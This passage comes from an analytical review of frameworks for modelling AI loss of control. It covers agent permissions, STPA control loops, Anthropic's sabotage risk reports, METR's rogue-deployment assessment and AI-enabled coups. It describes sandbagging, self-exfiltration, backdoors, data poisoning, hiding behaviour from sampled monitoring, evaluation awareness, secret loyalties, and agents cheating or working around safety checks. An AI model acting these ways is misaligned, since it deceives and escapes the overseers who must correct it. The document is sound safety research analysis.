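They then narrow the agent's remaining permissions. The agent could attach any file on the computer to an outgoing message, so the user either restricts attachments to one folder or approves each message before it goes out. The agent can see only whether a time is free on the calendar. The user could also let the agent see just the current conversation rather than the whole inbox, though this would make the agent less useful.

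The strength of this approach is that a team doesn't have to predict whether the agent will misbehave. But the team still needs to know what the agent is capable of. To complete the DAP checklist, it has to judge which harmful behaviours an affordance would make possible for that agent, and whether the agent could persuade people to give it more access. If the team underestimates the agent's capabilities, it will get both answers wrong.

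Stix and colleagues also expect the framework to become less effective over time. Restrictions make agents less useful, so there will be pressure to lift them. Much more capable systems might also get around the restrictions or persuade people to lift them.

### The "state of vulnerability" argument

This expectation leads Stix and colleagues to argue that loss of control will probably happen sooner or later. They think society is heading for a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one AI system has everything it would need to cause bounded or strict loss of control, or could get it unaided. Only a trigger would be missing. They compare this to sitting on a powder keg. The argument has five premises:

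1. AI capabilities will keep growing, including those that could contribute to loss of control.
2. Economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give AI systems more access, in settings where more is at stake.
3. These two trends will produce a state of vulnerability, either because people grant the access or because a system takes it.
4. In that state, a malfunction would trigger loss of control, and without a malfunction loss of control is implausible.
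5. Nobody can rule out malfunctions for the whole of a system's service life.

In the last two premises, "malfunction" includes misalignment. Stix and colleagues call every other kind a pure malfunction, in which the system stops working as intended although its goals are fine, so they think solving alignment would not remove the danger. They conclude that loss of control will eventually happen unless safeguards keep it "suspended" indefinitely.

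It is easy to accept that capabilities will generally grow, but harder to know whether they will grow far enough. Stix and colleagues say that nobody knows which capabilities matter or at what level, so they expect all of them to grow. That is enough only if capabilities can reach the dangerous level, and the paper doesn't show that they can, though it is plausible.

The premise about pressure has a little independent support. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that conflicts not fought between great powers make people more likely to deploy poorly controllable systems or to give them risky affordances. The paper acknowledges that it has less evidence for this than for the other dangers it examines, such as terrorism. Pressure can also make people more cautious, because a company harmed by one runaway agent has a reason to restrict the next. But the premise requires only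 one reckless organisation with a sufficiently powerful system, and it is hard to be confident that there will never be one.

The third premise has a problem of definition. Stix and colleagues define a state of vulnerability as one in which a malfunction would be sufficient to cause loss of control, but they also say that safeguards might contain the system and so keep loss of control suspended. A malfunction that safeguards would contain is not sufficient to cause loss of control, and if the safeguards would fail, society is relying on luck. It would be clearer to leave safeguards out of the definition and ask separately how often they fail.

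The fourth premise is false as stated. Someone could build an agent to escape all human control and release it on purpose. That agent would be doing what its maker intended, so it would be neither misaligned in the Playbook's sense nor broken. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that route and another in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence with no obvious malfunction. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study. Correcting the premise strengthens their case for concern, because even perfectly reliable systems could then end up beyond human control.

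The fifth premise is the most original. As an example of a pure malfunction, Stix and colleagues describe how the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, when asked about one very rare string of letters, explained the word "distribute" instead. The cause was a gap in the models that nobody knew about until users found it, not a hidden goal. Some faults of this kind will probably remain in any AI system. According to the summary published with Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), nobody has yet excluded all unknown failures from any complex technology.

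But the argument requires a malfunction that leads to loss of control, and most malfunctions don't. The comparison to a powder keg is therefore misleading, because any spark will set off gunpowder. A model that defines the wrong word does little harm, and an agent that crashes stops acting. An ordinary fault gives an agent no reason to keep pursuing a goal and work around anyone who tries to interfere, as a misaligned agent might.

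How much pure malfunctions matter therefore depends on where the system runs. If an AI system controls a power grid, a simple fault could spread blackouts across a country before engineers can intervene, and the damage could easily pass $1.4 billion. Bounded loss of control through a pure malfunction is therefore quite plausible. Strict loss of control is less plausible, because a fault would have to produce something very like a hostile plan to kill everyone, and Stix and colleagues give no example of a fault that could.

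The word "eventually" also needs support. Stix and colleagues say that every deployment is a roll of the dice unless the chance of a malfunction is zero. Suppose the chance of loss of control is the same every year, p. The chance of avoiding it for n years is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of losing control stays at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is about 37%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves every year as safeguards improve, the chance of never losing control is about 98%. Loss of control is therefore inevitable only if the risk persists or falls too slowly.

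Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, so they can't show which case applies. They rely on the precautionary principle, arguing that because nobody can prove that a malfunction will never cause loss of control, society should assume that one will. This is a sensible basis for planning but not evidence for the forecast. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios but still supports further research, partly because far more money goes into making AI capable than into making it safe.

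### Loss of control as a broken loop

Barrett and colleagues take their method from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. STAMP treats safety as keeping a system within set limits. In an accident, whoever was supposed to keep it there has lost control, which can happen even when every part works properly.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the technique for finding such accidents in advance. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who controls what, then look for four kinds of unsafe control action: failing to act when necessary, acting when it does harm, acting at the wrong time, and acting for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out why each one might happen.

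The diagram is built from loops, and the web shop with its AI agent has a simple one. The owner is the controller. He decides when to step in based on his process model, which is his understanding of how the agent behaves. He steps in through an actuator, such as a settings page where he can change the agent's instructions or switch it off. The agent and the orders it handles are the controlled process. He learns what the agent has been doing through a sensor, such as a weekly report on refunds, and updates his process model.

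In Barrett and colleagues' main example, an imaginary intelligence agency has legal access to suspected terrorists' chats and uses an AI agent to read them and flag any plan for a bombing. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with threats they learn about from other sources. They can change the agent's search terms or instructions, add checks, or take it out of service. The loss they want to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat.

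All four kinds of unsafe control action are possible here. Staff might leave a failing agent in service, update one that was working well, act too late, or put an agent back into service before it is safe. The table shows how a fault in each part of the loop could contribute.

| Part of the loop | In the example | A fault that could lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Staff who oversee the agent | They depend on the agent so much that they keep using it despite its mistakes |
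| Process model | Their understanding of the agent | They don't realise that plotters have adopted a new code, which the agent misses |
| Actuator | The people and systems that carry out changes | Testing and approval delay an update, and plots go unnoticed in the meantime |
| Controlled process | The agent and the officers who receive its flags | The agent's training to value privacy stops it flagging chats that would identify people |
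| Sensor | The samples and outside reports | The agent predicts which chats staff will sample and behaves well only on those |

In another scenario, the attempt to restore control causes the harm. The agent finds patterns that predict bomb plots better than the terms on the staff's list, and starts using them. Staff notice that it has ignored some chats containing the listed terms and order it to go back to the list, which causes it to miss more plots.

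The agent was pursuing the goal that the staff had set, and the staff responded reasonably to what they could see, so no part of the loop had broken in the usual sense. The trouble arose because the staff's understanding of the agent's behaviour did not match what it was doing. The case is another problem for the Playbook's claim that loss of control requires a malfunction, at least if losing control includes failing to keep a system within safe limits.

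Barrett and colleagues also describe how controls weaken over time. Staff become complacent when nothing goes wrong, or a regulator relaxes a rule after a quiet period that was only luck. These weaknesses build up until an event exposes several at once. This resembles a state of vulnerability within a single organisation, but Barrett and colleagues give different advice. Following Leveson, they warn against concentrating on the event that set off the accident. They recommend regular audits and a review whenever the system changes. Audits are practical because a team can inspect its own controls before any malfunction happens.

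### What the method does with misalignment

Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not address alignment, although misaligned goals appear throughout their lists of causes. The designers may reward slightly the wrong behaviour, training may produce a goal that nobody chose, or an agent may behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Barrett and colleagues treat each of these as a reason why the controller's process model is wrong. A team can use the framework to ask how staff would notice a bad goal and whether they could still stop the agent. It does not cover why training produces such goals, how often it does, or how to prevent it.

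The framework also isn't meant to settle whether anyone should train or deploy a more capable system, though it could influence that decision. Barrett and colleagues suggest that drawing the loop might show designers that nobody could control the system they are planning, in which case they should not build it.

There is little evidence so far of how well the method works for AI. The researchers found it straightforward to apply, but they had designed it themselves and used an invented case. They didn't compare it with other methods. They also limited their detailed analysis to human controllers overseeing a system already in operation, leaving out the system's design and training, the regulators above the controllers, and interactions between several agents.

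In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They found a named controller with the authority to expand an agent's deployment but none with the authority to reduce it. Companies may have someone with the authority to reduce deployment without saying so, but if they don't, testing the model would never reveal the problem. Carlucci and colleagues caution that another team working from the same documents would probably draw a different diagram and find different hazards.

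### Each method on the other's example

In one scenario, the intelligence agency's agent reads misinformation on the internet, decides that a certain group is harmless, and hides that it has stopped flagging that group's chats. A team using the DAP framework would have asked before deployment whether the agent needed internet access. Removing that access would rule out this scenario, but the agent would then understand less of the context and slang in the chats. Barrett and colleagues list granting access among the control actions that can go wrong, but they give no test for deciding which access is necessary.

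The DAP framework would do much less to prevent the agent's other failures. An agent that overlooks a bomb plot causes harm by doing nothing, and no limit on its access can prevent that. STPA covers this case because it starts from the loss and works backwards to everything that could allow it, including inaction.

STPA also exposes a weakness in the email example. Stix and colleagues suggest, among other safeguards, that the user approve every message before the agent sends it. An STPA analyst would ask what the user knows at that moment and how much time he has. After two hundred harmless messages, he may approve the next one without opening the attachment and so leak a confidential file, even though every permission was set correctly. Stix and colleagues worry about users who carelessly give an agent more access, but their example doesn't consider users who approve messages without reading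 them.

Neither analysis includes an adversary. Stix and colleagues exclude hijacking through malicious emails from their example, and Barrett and colleagues exclude malevolent people inside and outside the system. Their loop would therefore give no warning if the head of the intelligence agency told staff to use the agent on journalists. The staff would understand the agent correctly, it would follow their instructions, and the samples would show it working as intended.

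## How do AI developers and outside assessors model harm by a company's own agents?

The frameworks built for loss of control don't settle how likely a model is to misbehave. AI developers have to address that question because they use their own agents to write code, generate training data and help with safety research, sometimes before the model is available outside the company.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published risk reports about its own agents since October 2025. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) has reviewed several of these reports and has also assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, though not one that would have survived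 serious countermeasures.

### Sabotage by a company's own agent

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) models the threat of sabotage. In this scenario, an AI model with powerful affordances inside an organisation uses them, without anyone telling it to, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

Sabotage may cause harm long after it happens. Suppose an agent tests a new monitoring tool and falsely reports that it works. The report causes no harm until a year later, when the company relies on the tool to watch a much more capable model and misses what that model is doing.

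Anthropic prioritized sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half, from P to 1.5P or more. Because a rise to 1.5P adds 0.5P, Anthropic treats the expected harm from sabotage as about half that of the original danger.

The likelihood of sabotage depends on how much the company trusts its agents. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't do complex technical work reliably and people review everything the models produce. It considers sabotage highly plausible if models routinely do important technical work with as little supervision as a senior engineer gets. The likelihood would then depend on the models' goals and on how closely people monitor the models.

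Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 excludes cases in which deliberate human wrongdoing plays a central part. Its threat model therefore does not cover an executive who uses the company's agents for his own ends.

### The eight pathways

Anthropic listed eight pathways to this kind of harm, with two each concerning safety research, future models, escape from oversight, and other organisations that use Claude. The requirements and safeguards in the table are an interpretation based on what each pathway involves and the controls Anthropic describes.

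| Pathway | What the agent would have to do | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging: slightly poor work across many safety projects | Hold back consistently without the drop in quality standing out | Comparison with its other work; staff who use it every day |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research: spoiling one important result | Recognise which result matters and get a false one past the researchers | Repeated experiments; monitoring of the agent's sessions |
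| Code backdoors: hidden flaws that a later model could exploit | Write a flaw that reviewers miss and a later model finds | Automated checks on proposed code changes |
| Poisoned training data: passing its goals on to a later model | Alter enough data to change the later model without anyone noticing | Checks on the data; tests of the later model |
| Self-exfiltration: copying itself to outside computers and running there | Get its weights (the numbers that make up the model) out, then find computers to run on | Security around the weights |
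| Persistent rogue internal deployment: running unnoticed on the company's machines | Obtain computing power that nobody accounts for, and stay hidden | Security monitoring; tracking of computing use |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Exploit whatever access the other company gives it | The other company's safeguards; channels for reporting problems to Anthropic |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Slant advice that officials act on without checking | Officials' own checks and other sources of advice |

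Diffuse sandbagging is particularly hard to detect because the agent does nothing forbidden, and working at 90% of its ability leaves the same kind of log as working at 100%. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that sandbagging would probably be detected eventually and was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted this for an agent that holds back on purpose but was less confident about one that merely lacks motivation. He thinks the latter already happens to some extent, but doubts that the effect is large enough to be a serious problem yet.

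Discovering self-exfiltration afterwards may not help, because Anthropic can't recall a copy of a model running on someone else's computers the way it can undo a bad code change. Anthropic expects to catch and contain such attempts. Mowshowitz found that part of the argument unconvincing and saw no reason to presume that the damage from an escaped model would be limited.

### The general case against all eight

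Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 did not depend only on obstacles to particular pathways. It made four claims that, if true, would make all of them less likely:

1. Models trained by Anthropic's current methods probably don't have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently.
2. Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests.
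4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without showing it and to carry out long, complex plans, so it would find ambitious sabotage very difficult under monitoring.

Anthropic based the claim about training partly on experience with earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Customers and staff had used these models widely, and Anthropic had seen no warning signs of consistent dangerous goals. It acknowledged that this argument works only while each new model closely resembles the one before it. A model with such goals could also leave a clean record by doing nothing suspicious for months, though Anthropic doubted that such a model could appear without some clumsier failures first.

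Anthropic also examined what its training rewards. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so a task that an agent can do better by gaining influence might teach it to seek power. To check for this, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 its training code and had it score each training environment from 0 (no concern) to 100 (highly concerning). No environment scored above 18, apart from a small minority in which the grading failed. The check is useful, but the grader was closely related to the model under examination, so the scores wouldn't reveal any blind spot the two models shared.

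The remaining evidence came from attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose. Anthropic's researchers found that small changes to normal training didn't readily create a model with a consistent or subtle bad goal. One of their models misbehaved only in some settings. In another study, they had to use heavy-handed training to instil a hidden objective, and then more training to stop the model from readily revealing it. This is encouraging, but most of the models in these studies were less capable than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model might hide its objective better.

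Anthropic looked for dangerous goals directly by running simulated scenarios, studying the model's internal workings, monitoring early use and having outsiders test the model. A clean result from these tests is only as reliable as the claim that the model couldn't have fooled them. Anthropic accepted that none of its claims about the model's goals was sufficient alone. It also considered its case weaker for context-dependent misalignment, where a model pursues a dangerous goal only in narrow situations that the tests might not include.

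### From a pilot to a formal argument

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required a written case about misalignment only when a model crossed a threshold in AI research ability. Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. The company had therefore promised to write sabotage reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Version 3 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, introduced regular risk reports covering all of Anthropic's models.

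The first attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run. It assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025, based largely on evidence up to 20 August of that year (Anthropic, 2025), and had nine pathways rather than eight. The rating then stayed at "very low" through several generations of models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for Claude Mythos Preview, kept the rating but judged the risk higher than for earlier models. In June, the summary of the document accompanying Mythos 5 gave the risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected to "very low" to match the main text.

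| Date | Main models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

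The reasons for the rating changed more than the rating itself. The pilot relied heavily on Opus 4's incompetence, arguing that it was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes and couldn't reliably cover its tracks. It also argued that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. By February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Anthropic still cited the model's limits, but put evidence about its goals first. That evidence is harder to collect, because it is much easier to measure whether an agent completes a task than to determine why it behaved well.

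In August, Anthropic set out its argument more formally. It divided the total risk into misalignment that arises by itself and leads to harm through the eight pathways, misalignment that arises by itself and leads to harm in some other way, and misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. It then divided the pathway risk again, by kind of misalignment, and treated each kind as a product:

expected harm = p × h × u

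Here p is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic described these quantities in words rather than numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|
| Known: Anthropic has reason to think it exists | Its expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |
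| Unknown and pervasive: it would appear across a wide range of situations | It is very unlikely to exist; safeguards would be only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown and context-dependent: it appears in situations narrow enough for tests to miss | Its expected harm is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this; safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |

Anthropic reported misalignment in Mythos 5.1, a later model. In rare cases, an agent worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs that Anthropic monitored. Ten million outputs could still include nearly a thousand such cases at that rate, so the argument has to depend on each case doing little harm.

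For the other two kinds, the assessment depends almost entirely on whether models have what Anthropic calls strong covert capabilities, the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. If models lack them, the absence of alarming behaviour is good evidence that there is no problem. If they have them, p might be higher than Anthropic thinks because its tests missed the problem, and u might be higher because its monitors would miss it too. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail in that case. Mowshowitz thought even "somewhat likely" was too optimistic for pervasive misalignment, because a company that had failed to notice it would be badly placed to limit the damage.

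### How much would monitoring catch?

Anthropic's case for its safeguards is partly statistical. A misaligned agent would probably try something harmful more than once, many of the attempts would happen where monitors could see them, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and staff would then step in. If monitors cover a share m of the agent's activity, catch a share d of the attempts they see, and the agent makes n independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is

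1 − (1 − m × d)ⁿ

Suppose that monitors cover half of the activity and catch 80% of what they see. They would have a 40% chance of catching a single attempt, but about a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts.

This reasoning assumes that the attempts are independent. An agent that could tell when nobody was watching would act at those moments, so ten attempts would be little easier to catch than one. The same is true if all the attempts exploit one gap in the monitoring. Mowshowitz also doubted that Anthropic would notice in practice, because it learned that agents in its own security tests were reaching real websites only when it reviewed old records.

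### Why the rating rose in August

Anthropic concluded that the risk from the eight pathways was still "very low" if its claims held, but rated it "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company attributed the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents. These explanations are compatible, since agents that had broken into real systems during tests would give Anthropic less reason to trust its account of how its models behave.

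Model 2, which Anthropic used heavily for coding and other agentic work but had no plans to release, added to the uncertainty. Anthropic found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than about models in earlier reports, because the company's most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in ability. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. These scores matter for this threat model because Anthropic had said in February that sabotage becomes plausible once agents can do roughly what its research scientists do.

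Mowshowitz pointed out that the total risk could hardly have been rated lower than "low", since Anthropic had given that rating to one component, deliberately engineered misalignment. Anthropic reasoned that a capable backdoor would be difficult to hide and that few people would have a motive to plant one. The argument about motive seems weak for a secret loyalty, which would serve the person who planted it.

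Anthropic's February and August ratings cover slightly different threats. The February rating included agents that do damage through innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In August, Anthropic renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and, by Mowshowitz's account, explicitly excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. It also defined misalignment as something within a model's computation that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. Under this definition, an agent that carelessly starts a hundred copies of itself has made an error but isn't necessarily misaligned. The rating rose despite the narrower definition, which makes the increase slightly more significant than it looks.

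### What the reviewers disputed

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It had access to drafts that included the passages Anthropic removed from the public version. Its main disagreement was about misaligned reasoning that works more like instinct than planning. Anthropic could fail to notice an agent that has picked up a habit of favouring certain results, because it might write nothing suspicious for a monitor to read, unlike an agent that writes out a scheme to deceive its supervisors.

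METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 because Anthropic revised the report. In the first, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the 11 February version generally clear but wanted further analysis in some places. The second covered a version received on 3 March, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report similarly. METR (2026) also reviewed the original and updated versions of the automated research part of the broader February risk report.

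According to PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, two of METR's main concerns about the Opus 4.6 report were that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected, and evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. These summaries are less trustworthy than METR's own text, but both concerns are consistent with METR's criticism of the pilot.

Evaluation awareness can make a clean test result almost worthless. Suppose that before testing there is a 2% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a safe model always passes. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is then

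(0.02 × f) / (0.02 × f + 0.98)

where f is the share of dangerous models that pass. If the tests catch nine dangerous models out of ten, f is 0.1 and the chance falls from 2% to about 0.2%. If dangerous models usually recognise the tests and 80% of them pass, it falls only to 1.6%. In August, Anthropic maintained that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests. Mowshowitz objected that the problem is worst in the very case the tests are for, because a model with dangerous goals has the most to gain from behaving well when it recognises a test. He made a similar point about context-dependent misalignment, since the context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it.

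He also rejected Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling was sufficient. Anthropic had tried to identify every serious pathway and had an answer for each of the eight it found. But it had designed those answers for the eight pathways, so they are little evidence of how well it would handle a ninth. A fairer test would be to see how the existing safeguards handle a threat that nobody considered when building them. This objection applies to nearly any list of threats, including those of OWASP and MAESTRO, but it matters more when a company uses the list to argue that its total risk is low.

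The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review since April 2026. According to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report.

### Means, motive and opportunity

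Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with each on which private facts it could disclose, and then published a joint assessment.

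METR was looking for the possibility of a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as a detective might:

- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed, given the company's safeguards?

An agent must have means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. A highly capable agent with no tendency to misbehave lacks a motive, and one that misbehaves often but can barely use a computer lacks the means. Assessing the three separately helps a company choose a remedy, since better monitoring reduces opportunity but doesn't change the agent's abilities or inclinations. STRIDE and MAESTRO largely leave out motive when there is no attacker.

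METR designed the exercise to assess companies periodically rather than each model on release. Periodic assessments can cover Model 2, which works on Anthropic's systems every day. A check before public release would never happen, because Anthropic doesn't plan to release the model. The danger also depends on the company's permissions, monitoring and working habits, so the same model could be much safer at one company than at another.

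Release decisions often depend on the narrower question of what a model can do. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. In METR's terms, a threshold of this kind mostly concerns means. OpenAI couldn't determine from it alone whether its agents might misuse the access they already have, or whether anyone would notice.

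### What METR found

The most detailed figures come from URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-generated digest of METR's full report, so they are best treated as provisional. The grouping under METR's three headings is approximate.

| Heading | Evidence in the digest |
|---|---|
| Means | Agents could handle tasks that take a skilled person two days or more, about the limit of what METR's tests could measure |
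| Motive | METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment; 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating |
| Opportunity | Monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios; agents scored about 72% on a test of subversion, against about 90% for human experts |

The evidence about motive is the hardest to interpret. An agent that cheats on a difficult task has broken a rule to get a better score, which is very different from wanting to run in secret. But an agent might start a small rogue deployment for an equally ordinary reason, such as using extra copies of itself to finish a job its supervisors had told it to stop.

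The monitoring figure comes from artificial scenarios, so the real rate could be higher or lower. METR (2026) also reported that one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher concluded that the software had weaknesses, but that it would be very hard for current models to exploit them without being caught.

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, so a company that took serious measures to find and remove one would probably have succeeded. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

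This could be consistent with Anthropic's rating of "very low" from the same period, because the two organisations were answering different questions. METR asked whether a rogue deployment could plausibly begin, even a small one that did little damage. Anthropic estimated the expected harm from catastrophes, to which a small, short-lived deployment would add almost nothing. If METR is also right that robustness is growing fast, Anthropic's rating will depend less on agents being unable to sustain a rogue deployment and more on their having no inclination to start one.

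URIBurner notes that METR excluded indirect ways of undermining human control. This is a large omission because an agent can quietly distort safety research while doing its assigned work, without needing to run unauthorized. Several of Anthropic's pathways seem to fall into this gap, including diffuse sandbagging and the sabotage of government decisions. METR's finding that agents couldn't sustain a robust rogue deployment therefore provides little reassurance about those pathways.

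### How independent was the assessment?

METR had more freedom than in its earlier work because the companies had no right to approve the joint report. But METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its private information, and that the companies could remove or anonymise private facts about themselves. METR flagged a removal only if it considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

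METR needs good relations with the companies it assesses, and it acknowledged that this influenced its decisions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it concealed a serious danger. A greater concern for future rounds is that a company with alarming results could withdraw without anyone knowing, leaving readers with an assessment of only the companies that stayed.

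After the security incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic commissioned METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR wider access in one respect than it had before. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators.

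## How is power concentration modelled when the threat is the person in charge?

METR's search for rogue deployments covers agents that run without human knowledge or permission. If the head of an AI company orders its agents to work for him alone, they have his permission, so METR's definition doesn't cover them. MAESTRO and OWASP's list would miss this threat too, because they treat whoever runs an agent as its defender.

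The most detailed model of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They consider what would happen if AI could replace the people whom a would-be ruler needs today. The people they consider most likely to attempt a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They explain well how such a coup could work, but say much less about how likely one is.

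### What stops a coup today

Davidson described two main kinds of coup in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). In a military coup, officers suddenly and illegally seize power. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on his own power, as happened in Venezuela.

A military coup depends on what soldiers believe about one another. Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and so join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the army already supports them. If nobody contradicts them, a small minority can succeed. The same logic protects established democracies, because soldiers loyal to the constitution expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

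Plotters also need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that couldn't run the country well without the rest of society, and became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

### Three ways AI could remove these checks

Forethought considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. It identifies three risk factors, each removing a different human check.

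| Risk factor | How it could work | Check it removes | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforce openly loyal to one leader | AI replaces soldiers and officials, and obeys him even when he breaks the law | People who refuse orders, resign or tell the press | AI that follows the law; command of military AI divided among several people |
| Secret loyalties | An executive has AI build a hidden allegiance into later models, which armies and ministries buy | Engineers who would notice the tampering | Audits of models, data and code; security that applies to executives; several suppliers |
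| Exclusive access to powerful capabilities | A few people have far better hacking, strategy or weapons design than anyone else | Rivals and colleagues with equally good tools | Sharing capabilities with staff, auditors and legislators; oversight of weapons research |

Open loyalty can arise without a conspiracy. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots will obey illegal orders in some situations. Davidson thought a loyal robot army would clearly violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he wasn't confident the text would forbid it.

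Training AI to obey the law would help, but in a constitutional crisis people disagree about what the law requires. Forethought examined three ways to handle this and found a danger in each. If AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power. If it defers to a committee or court, that body could stage a coup itself. If it interprets the text independently, someone may find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing the rules on as many strange cases as possible. Dividing command seems a stronger safeguard, since it doesn't require AI to resolve constitutional disputes.

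Exclusive access could arise across the industry or within a single company. Rising costs could leave only one or two developers at the frontier, and a government might merge those that remain. Inside a company, executives could reserve dangerous capabilities for themselves while AI replaces the staff who would otherwise have used the same models. The executives could then hack into an army's autonomous weapons, or use automated factories to build their own.

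Davidson was less sure that a head of state could stage a coup through exclusive access alone. He thought the most obvious use of such access would be to get advice on placing loyal AI in the army and government, so the three risk factors reinforce one another.

### How a secret loyalty would work

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argue that public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties but that secret ones need technical remedies. They classify secret loyalties by how widely they are triggered and how widely they act, a distinction that Banerjee (2026) adopts in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* For the ministry whose staff-vetting agents secretly serve the head of the company that made them, the four combinations might look like this:

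| | Fixed action | Action the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | On reading a code phrase, it approves one named applicant | When a case concerns the company's regulator, it does whatever would help him |
| Broad trigger | It marks down his critics in every report | It looks for ways to help him in every task |

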